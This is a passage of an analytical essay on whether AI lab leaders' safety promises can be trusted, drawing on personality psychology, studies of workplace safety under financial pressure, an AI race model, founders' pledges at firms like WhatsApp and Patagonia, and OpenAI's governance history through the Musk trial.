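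Even an expensive act is evidence of a lab's honesty only if it would hurt a dishonest lab more than an honest one. A full-page newspaper advertisement about safety costs both the same, so it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

### Nine hours in September

At 10 a.m. New York time on Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts the responses that day. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who no longer ran Google DeepMind's daily operations, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

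The leaders had good reasons to be alarmed. They spoke after a series of hacking incidents and startling demonstrations by new models, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) writes that Anthropic's employees, including its chief executive, honestly believe their product might destroy humanity. The technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

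Others saw mainly self-interest. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, called the push for oversight an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from competition. According to Olson, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have often pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Later that month, experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, as PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported.

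The timing fits this reading too. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Warning that a product could end the world seems unlikely to attract investors, although it does imply that the product is powerful.

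The critics' motives deserve the same scrutiny. An investor may hold shares in companies that stricter rules would hurt, and an adviser to an administration that opposes regulation has reason to call it a trick. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either the critics' argument or Amodei's wrong.

Baker's view shows that the two readings are compatible. A frightened leader and a greedy one could both welcome a slowdown that binds every rival, so the endorsements are poor evidence of which kind of leader made them. They also give no basis for ranking the four men, since all four endorsed the same idea. Agreeing carried little risk, because nobody had yet settled what "slow" meant and it would have been hard to catch anyone breaking his word. Musk had already signed a public letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched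 xAI that same year.

Amodei may not deserve more credit for speaking first, even though he took a bigger risk than the others, who could see how people reacted before they joined in. Raghunandan and Rajgopal argued that the original signatories of the Roundtable statement also took a bigger risk than the 59 who joined later, and so must have had stronger reasons to sign. But the original signatories had worse records than comparable companies, while the latecomers did not differ from companies that never signed. There were few latecomers, so this is weak evidence, but the strongest reason for going first may be a need for good publicity.

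The endorsements may still make later bad conduct harder to defend, even if they reveal nothing about the leaders who made them. Now that four leaders have said publicly that development should slow down, each of them will have a harder time calling the idea absurd, and employees and legislators can quote his words back to him.

That night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In one way this is a good test, because a lab that slows down alone gives up money and gains no protection from rivals, so a leader who didn't care about the danger would have little reason to do it.

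But failing the test would prove much less than Sacks claimed. Amodei had argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Someone who sincerely believes this may refuse to slow down alone out of concern for safety. Refusing is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity, although slowing down alone is fairly good evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model came closer to what Sacks had asked for than anything the four leaders wrote that Saturday.

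Two announcements from the same weekend also involved action. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This could be an expensive sacrifice, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have sold shares otherwise.

The other was about *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who have nearly the same access to a lab's staff and systems as employees do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to admit them, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Admitting them has the structure of a costly signal, because a lab with something to hide has more to lose from letting evaluators in.

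Inviting evaluators is weak evidence of a lab's character if the lab chooses them, pays them and can stop them from publishing, because even a careless lab could invite evaluators on those terms at little risk. Olson reports that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the two companies' models. Sceptics also object to METR, the evaluator that Anthropic suggested, because of its personal and financial ties to the company.

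### Why word choice may reveal more than a declaration

In a study of financial fraud by Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni, chief executives who used fewer words about duty and concern for others in public were more likely to run companies that had falsified their accounts. This link is surprising if stated values are such a poor guide.

One explanation is that the researchers were measuring a habit of word choice. A leader can declare in a single sentence that he values integrity, and most companies' websites already say the same. Controlling his word choice over three years and about 15,000 words is much harder, especially if he hasn't been told that anyone is counting. The word counts also differed between leaders, while a declaration that nearly everyone makes hardly varies.

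Research on climate change supports part of this. *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, by Dzielinski, Eugster and colleagues, studied conference calls in which managers around the world read prepared remarks about their results to investors and then answered questions. Companies whose managers talked about climate more than their business would suggest later did better at reducing their carbon emissions. After the Paris Agreement of 2015, only what managers said in their answers still predicted the change in emissions. The scripted remarks seem to have lost their predictive value because climate had become a standard topic.

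Chava, Du and Malakar (2021), in *Do Managers Walk the Talk on Environmental and Social Issues?*, similarly found that American companies that discussed the environment more on these calls did more to cut pollution. But *Neither Purpose Nor Profit* (2024) found that more talk about climate came before lower earnings and did not go with better environmental ratings. Managers may therefore have been using the subject to distract investors from bad news. As with the Roundtable signatories, the findings may conflict partly because ratings are a less direct measure of conduct than emissions.

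This explanation doesn't resolve every problem with the fraud study. Its texts included shareholder letters and press releases, which executives rarely write alone and which lawyers and publicists review carefully, so the scores may partly describe a company's public relations department. The scores for moral words did better than chance but were often wrong.

Judging character by counting words would be even harder at an AI lab. Safety is part of what the labs sell, and a leader who writes long essays about catastrophe will use many moral words because of the subject. Outsiders would do better to compare how different leaders answer the same awkward question, preferably one they did not expect. Even that may stop working once leaders know what people are listening for. Anyone can now use an AI model to make a speech sound more concerned for others, but a model can't as easily help a chief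 executive during three hours of hostile questions.

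## How far do pressure and growth override a founder's intentions?

Even if we judge a leader's character correctly, the leader may act differently when money runs short, a rival pulls ahead or new owners arrive. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how consistently people behave, and their data show which forecasts about a leader are worth making.

### Single acts and long averages

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people behave too inconsistently for broad traits to describe them well. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, correlations between personality scores and behaviour, or between behaviour in two different situations, seldom went above 0.30, or at most 0.40.

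In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren a set of honesty tests and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between the tests, so a child who cheated a lot was only slightly more likely to steal. Vranas (2009), in *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, lists this result with several lower ones, including average correlations of 0.19 for college students' punctuality in six settings and 0.08 for conscientious behaviour among 63 undergraduates over ten weeks.

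Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that these were mostly correlations between single acts, and that averages over many acts are far more predictable. A person may snap at a colleague because they slept badly, but over a year the good and bad nights largely cancel out.

The arithmetic is simple if we treat each act as a lasting tendency plus whatever was peculiar to the occasion. If two acts by the same person correlate at *r*, the tendency accounts for a share *r* of the variance and the occasion for 1 − *r*. Averaging *n* acts leaves the tendency's part alone and divides the occasion's part by *n*, so the reliability of the average is

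*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

For *r* = 0.15 and *n* = 20, that is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.0425), or about 0.78, which is the expected correlation between people's averages over 20 acts and their averages over another 20. Diener and Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), sampled 42 people on 3,512 occasions in daily life and also found that single responses were inconsistent while averages were stable.

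We can use the same assumptions to calculate how well a long record predicts one new act. The last column in this table gives the chance of correctly picking which of two people will behave more cautiously, if their behaviour follows a bell curve.

| What we know | What we predict | Correlation | Chance of picking correctly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One act | One act | 0.15 | 55% |
| 20 acts | Average of the next 20 | 0.78 | 78% |
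| 20 acts | One act | 0.34 | 61% |
| Unlimited acts | One act | 0.39 | 63% |

Mischel and Epstein were therefore each right about a different kind of prediction. Even someone who knew a person's tendencies perfectly could not predict a single act with a correlation above 0.39 (the square root of 0.15), which is close to the limit Mischel reported.

Much of a lab's safety conduct consists of repeated decisions about hiring, budgets, testing and disclosure, and a leader's record should be a fair guide to those. Even a long record should be less useful for predicting a single decision, and the most important decision may happen only once. For example, Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely may be tested only once, or never.

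The table's figures also hold only if the next act resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true for the head of a lab. If 20 public appearances correlate with one another at 0.4, but each correlates at only 0.08 with a decision made under extreme pressure, the average of all 20 correlates with that decision at about 0.12. The forecaster would then pick the more cautious of two leaders only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

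Situations also have limited influence on behaviour. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on how circumstances change behaviour into correlations. They found effects between about 0.36 and 0.42, roughly equal to Mischel's upper limit for traits. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in social psychology at 0.21.

### A dime in a phone booth

Philosophers took up the argument thirty years after Mischel. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) begins with an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin return helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not. Doris concluded that "people typically lack character", using "character" to mean traits such as compassion that hold up across very different circumstances.

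Doris did allow for what he called *local traits*, which are stable but narrow. For example, an executive might always delay a launch when testers find a security hole but never delay one over an ambiguous result. Calling her "cautious" would hide that difference, which a forecaster needs to know. Doris also thought that the same person commonly has both admirable and deplorable local traits.

Gilbert Harman went further in 1999, suggesting that there might be no such thing as character. He softened this in 2009, writing that social psychology does not show "there are no character traits" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Psychology*, 2006).

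Their critics had several replies. The dime experiment has had replication problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), although other studies of mood and helping show a similar pattern. Some defenders of virtue say that good character was always supposed to be rare, so experiments on ordinary people can't refute it. Rachana Kamtekar and others argue that seemingly inconsistent behaviour may be a sensible response to different demands. In one study, 63% of people with time to spare stopped for a stranger who seemed to be in distress, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Those in a hurry had promised to give a talk, and perhaps some of them thought they should keep that promise, though others never noticed the stranger.

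The head of a lab could give the same kind of excuse for rushing a test, since he has promises to keep to customers and investors. Even if the excuse is a good one, a forecaster still has to expect the test to be rushed.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments bear more directly on companies. In the best-known version, 65% of participants gave an innocent person what they believed were lethal electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. When two authority figures gave contradictory orders, participants stopped almost at once. They were the same kind of people, but this time someone in charge had objected. This suggests asking whether anyone senior at a lab can say no in front of the staff.

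Vranas drew the most sweeping conclusion, that most people are neither good nor bad overall because they would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others, and that we almost never know enough about a particular person to conclude that he is an exception. His argument depends on treating a person's acts in different situations as nearly independent. That is reasonable for two or three acts, but an average over many acts can be reliable even when the correlations between them are small. At Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.26, the average of 20 honesty tests would have a reliability of about 0.88. A forecaster also needs to know only whether a leader is more likely than somebody else to hide a bad test result, not whether he is good overall.

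Mischel himself later wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places" for the coherence of personality. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* explains that one of the theories that came out of the debate treats personality as a system that turns particular situations into particular responses. A profile of a lab's leader based on this theory would list what he does when a test is ambiguous, when a rival has just launched a product, or when a subordinate embarrasses him in a meeting. Few published profiles contain this kind of information.

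### When circumstances leave room for personality

*Situation strength* is how far rules, incentives and expectations lead different people to act alike. At a red light beside a police car, cautious and reckless drivers both stop. On an empty road at night, an observer can tell them apart by how they drive.

The *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares strong situations to exam questions that are too easy or too hard. Such questions can't separate good students from bad ones because everyone gets them right or everyone gets them wrong. For an AI lab, whether to delay a model is an easy question when the lab loses nothing by waiting. Whether to hold back a mildly risky model when the alternative to releasing it is bankruptcy would be a very hard one, which nearly every leader might fail. A decision therefore reveals much about a lab's leader only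 when the safe choice requires a moderate sacrifice.

In *The Person-Situation Debate Revisited* (2015), Timothy Judge and Cindy Zapata combined earlier studies and found that all five of the broad traits psychologists usually measure predicted job performance better where the work was unstructured and employees could make their own decisions. They looked at job performance rather than safety, but the studies of companies show a similar pattern for accidents, where a chief executive's overconfidence mattered less if unions were strong.

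Competition limits how much a leader's character affects safety, even though the shortage of binding safety laws should leave it plenty of room. When competitive pressure is low, a chief executive can decide freely how much to spend on testing, and character may well show in that decision. But in the week after a rival releases a better model, investors, staff and customers all want a response, and a cautious leader may act much as a reckless one would.

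### Profit targets and injuries

Studies of workplace injuries show how financial pressure affects safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) looked at companies that had narrowly met stock market analysts' profit forecasts. Even a small miss can be very expensive. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel cite eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed one quarter's forecast by one cent.

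Caskey and Ozel matched official injury records for 2002 to 2011 with the accounts of 868 companies. They singled out companies that had met the earnings forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, because managers there were the most likely to have strained to reach it. The median workplace in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies. That is about 1 worker in 24 instead of 1 in 27, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated the gap at roughly 12%.

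People at these companies seem to have worked faster or longer while managers cut spending on things like training and supervision. Injuries rose with output per worker and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record.

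This is good evidence that profit targets can lead to injuries, but it doesn't entirely separate pressure from character. Suppose two companies are each about to miss their forecast by one cent. One chief executive orders overtime and cancels the safety training, and the company just meets its forecast. The other refuses to do this, and the company misses. Only the first company is in the high-injury group, so that group probably contains a disproportionate share of managers who were willing to give in to the pressure.

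The analysts whose forecasts put pressure on companies may also make them safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analyst coverage seems to improve safety in general but harm it when a company is a cent or two short of the earnings forecast. If Anthropic lists its shares, it can expect both effects.

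*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) comes closer to holding the managers constant. Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were about 5.6% higher the next year. Bad management could explain both the debt and the injuries, so they also studied three sources of change in companies' cash that were unrelated to how well the companies were run: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price.

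Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries generally fell when money came in and rose when it ran short, especially at companies with a lot of debt. Their estimates imply that one standard deviation more cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by between 8.4 and 11.9%. The three events they studied affected different companies, so a hidden difference in managers' skill could explain the results only if it happened to coincide with all three. However, an older and smaller study found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

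They suggest that safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A manager who cuts safety training can see the saving in this quarter's budget, but not the accident that the training would have prevented.

Raising billions may not free a lab from this problem, because money can bring a different kind of pressure. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that when world metal prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased at American metal mines, even though the mines had more to spend. In a boom, time spent on safety means lost production when prices are high. When a mine had more cash but no more to gain from digging faster, injuries fell.

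Frontier labs seem more like mines in a boom than factories short of cash, because a two-month delay adds little to their salary costs but loses them many customers. Extra funding may therefore improve safety less than a forecaster would hope, particularly if investors provided it to speed things up.

Pressure and growth have moderate effects, and they don't cancel out the leader's influence. Chief executives who had lived through disasters as children had a larger effect on injuries where pressure to meet profit targets was strong. A leader who cares about safety may matter most when someone has to refuse cuts to it.

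### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what competition alone could do to safety, even among teams that all want to avoid a disaster. Their rules are as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
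- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins the race to build the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Enmity (*e*) ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

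Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

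*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

(If this exceeds 1, they all choose complete safety.) At this point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a *Nash equilibrium*. More rivals and more enmity both lower the safety that teams choose.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

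| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capability generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see when the runner-up is close behind, and it cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap between them and *e* is the level of enmity. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little. And if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

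The labs are probably closest to the last column, since they publish test scores and outside organisations rank their AI models every few weeks. Disclosure of safety problems is separate, and the model does not cover it.

In the model, a leader's character matters mainly through enmity, or how much he would hate to see a rival succeed. All the teams fear a disaster equally, but they still take large risks if their enmity is strong. A chief executive can feel this way without being greedy or vain, because he may sincerely believe that the rival is reckless or answers to a dictator. The more firmly he believes it, the more danger he will accept to win.

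The numbers mean little because the model is so simple, with one race, one winner, no regulators and no small accidents to learn from. But people in an experiment behaved somewhat as it predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. It may therefore be worth knowing a lab's position in the race as well as its leader's temperament.

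### If one lab holds back

In a race, people willing to slow down may not stay in front. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may build superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

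This *selection effect* can change who leads an industry without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of all lab leaders are cautious and half are bold. The industry goes through three crises, and in each one a cautious leader has a 30% chance of losing the job or running a lab that falls behind the leading ones, while a bold leader has a 10% chance. Afterwards, only about 32% of the remaining leaders are cautious, because most of the cautious ones have gone. An outsider might wrongly conclude that power had corrupted the leaders.

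In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that a lab or country gains by racing regardless of what its rivals do. They argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so holding back can slow them down too. The laboratory experiment gives this argument some support, since participants responded to what their opponents did.

The race model can be made to show both effects if we let two teams behave differently. Set *μ* and *e* to 1, with neither team knowing any capabilities. If both teams compete as usual, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Now let one of them commit to complete safety:

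| What the rival does | Rival's safety | Chance the careful team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Believes the commitment and adjusts | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| Doesn't believe it and races as before | 0.50 | 13% | 44% |

If a rival believes the careful team's commitment, the rival can take more precautions because it no longer needs to take as many risks to win. The careful team usually loses the race, but it makes everyone much safer. If the rival doesn't believe the commitment, the careful team gives up most of its chance of winning and achieves very little.

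So a leader's reputation among rivals could matter more than the public's opinion of him. The commitment is also hard to keep. Once the rival has relaxed to 0.82, the careful team would gain by secretly dropping its own safety to about 0.7, and a rival who expects that won't relax. Outside inspection would help by letting a sincere leader prove that he was keeping his word.

### Founders' promises outside AI

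Founders in other industries have promised never to do certain things for money. A few well-known cases show different ways such promises fail or survive.

In 1998, when Google was a Stanford research project, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and against the needs of consumers. Two years later, with investors waiting for revenue and the dot-com boom collapsing, Google began to sell advertisements. Brin and Page had never pledged to do without advertising, and they kept the ads labelled and separate from the ordinary results, so this was more a change of mind than a broken promise. The reversal is still striking because they were in control of the company and understood the conflict of interest they were accepting.

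WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, pledged not to sell advertising. Koum explained why on the company's blog in 2012, and when Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, he assured users that no ads would interrupt their messages. The founders' contract also entitled them to receive all their shares early if Facebook started to make money from the service in ways they had not agreed to.

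In 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, left the following year after disagreements over how to make money from the service, and gave up about $850 million in shares. "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit," he told *Forbes* in 2018. His co-founder, Jan Koum, also left. In June 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced advertisements in a WhatsApp tab separate from private chats.

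Acton gave up $850 million, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. His values seem to have been what he said they were, and users who trusted him had judged him correctly. Their forecast was wrong because the decision stopped being his when WhatsApp was sold to Facebook in 2014. One related commitment did survive the sale, as WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages in 2016, under Facebook's ownership.

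Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, moved away from its original way of working more gradually. It was a certified B Corp, meaning it met outside standards for its treatment of workers, communities and the environment, and it stayed certified when it listed its shares in 2015. By 2017 the shares had fallen below their original price and activist investors were demanding lower costs. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year it gave up its certification, because keeping it would have meant changing its legal form. Etsy didn't abandon everything, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

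Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, is the usual example of a founder who kept his word. In the 1980s, Yvon Chouinard committed the company to giving part of its income to environmental causes, an amount later fixed at 1% of sales. In 2022 his family transferred the whole company, worth about $3 billion, to a trust that controls the votes and a non-profit that receives the profits. But Chouinard had never sold shares to the public, so he never faced the pressure that Dickerson did. His early decision to stay private and accept slower growth may have been the most informative one he made.

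Costco is a better test because it has been publicly traded since 1985. Its co-founder Jim Sinegal insisted on limiting the markup on most goods to about 15%, and analysts complained for years that the company was too generous to customers and employees. Sinegal kept the limit, and it remained after he retired. It probably lasted partly because low prices attracted members, whose fees made the limit good for business. A promise to delay a dangerous model has no such commercial benefit, at least until customers or insurers start to reward it.

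Staying in control, as Chouinard did, usually costs a founder money. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), the management scholar Noam Wasserman looked at 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. After three years, half the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a public listing. Four out of five of those who stepped down were forced to. In a 2017 study of 6,130 start-ups, he found that each additional level of control a founder kept, over the board or the chief executive's job, was associated with a 17 to 22% lower valuation.

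Wasserman's figures don't prove that control destroys value. The most promising companies attract the investors who can demand the most in return, and some founders may keep control only because no investor wanted it. Still, a founder who needs a lot of capital generally has to give up some control to get it, and frontier labs need more capital than almost any other company. The leaders of the main labs have so far been unusual in keeping their posts. A forecaster who relies on a founder's promise should therefore read the terms of each new funding round, because those terms can weaken the founder's power to keep that promise.

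Google, WhatsApp and Etsy are weak evidence that founders usually break their promises, because reporters write about a pledge when somebody breaks it, and a kept one usually produces no event to report. If founders made 100 promises and kept 70, and the press covered 60% of the broken ones and 10% of the kept ones, readers would hear about 18 broken promises and 7 kept ones. They would think that founders break their word 72% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Avoiding this error requires listing a company's promises first, including the dull ones, and then finding out what happened to each.

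## What does OpenAI's record show?

OpenAI offers the longest test of these ideas at an AI lab. The company has made public promises since 2015, and two of its founders wrote down their doubts about Altman in 2017. We can check what became of each promise and whether trusting or distrusting Altman would have led to better forecasts.

### The founding promises

In December 2015, Altman, Musk, Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders said that donors had committed $1 billion and that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world.

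In April 2018 OpenAI published a more detailed Charter about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to put its duty to humanity first and to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also promised to stop competing with another careful project with similar values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

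OpenAI gradually weakened its promise about publishing. In its Charter, the company had already warned that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition as well as safety. A reader of the Charter would not have expected competition to be a reason.

OpenAI never received the full $1 billion. It later said it had received roughly $130 million in donations. Musk contributed $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

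OpenAI has never invoked its promise to help a rival. A breach would be hard to prove, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is close to success.

Altman's recent statements are even less binding. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) looked forward to a future in which AI gives people more capability and agency. TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* noted a change from OpenAI's earlier statements. A promise to course-correct is hard to break, because almost any change of policy would count as keeping it.

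### Control by a non-profit

Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

This change already departed from OpenAI's promise to work free of financial pressure, but OpenAI announced it openly and offered the non-profit's control and a cap on profits as protections. It removed the cap in October 2025, when it gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit still legally controls the company.

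The non-profit also nearly lost control of OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer run the business. Former employees and charities objected, and OpenAI held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. A prediction in 2019 that the non-profit would keep control would therefore have been right on paper, but partly because of the two attorneys general.

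### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

This was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of what the company had in 2023 would be only 1.25% of the total after four years.

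OpenAI does not seem to have delivered even that. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, *Fortune* magazine interviewed people familiar with the team and reported that it had never received close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI never published how much computing power the team used.

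### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Also in May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he believed he could lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the threat but should have. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may have signed them without reading that clause, which would be careless rather than dishonest. Either way, outsiders had been judging OpenAI while some of its best-informed critics were under pressure to keep quiet.

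OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their agreements. In June, a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let employees raise concerns openly.

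### Five days in November

The board that dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 controlled the non-profit, and most of its members owned no part of the business. OpenAI had offered this arrangement as a safeguard. The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave some examples in 2024. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, and misled other directors in an attempt to remove her.

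The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire them. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had also told them almost nothing to explain why they should accept the loss. Even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

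The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the old board had acted within its powers. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

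People on both sides quoted this review as support, though it neither cleared Altman of misleading the board nor found that he had endangered anyone. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers dealt with particular accusations such as Toner's.

### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking their commitment to keep OpenAI a non-profit and of enriching themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman off the board.

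Altman's honesty became central to the case. Musk's lawyer confronted him with comments from eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. After a long pause, she answered "Not always". She also said he had undermined her and set executives against one another. In a private memo to him in September 2022, she had complained of constant panic and a "do-everything and do it fast" approach.

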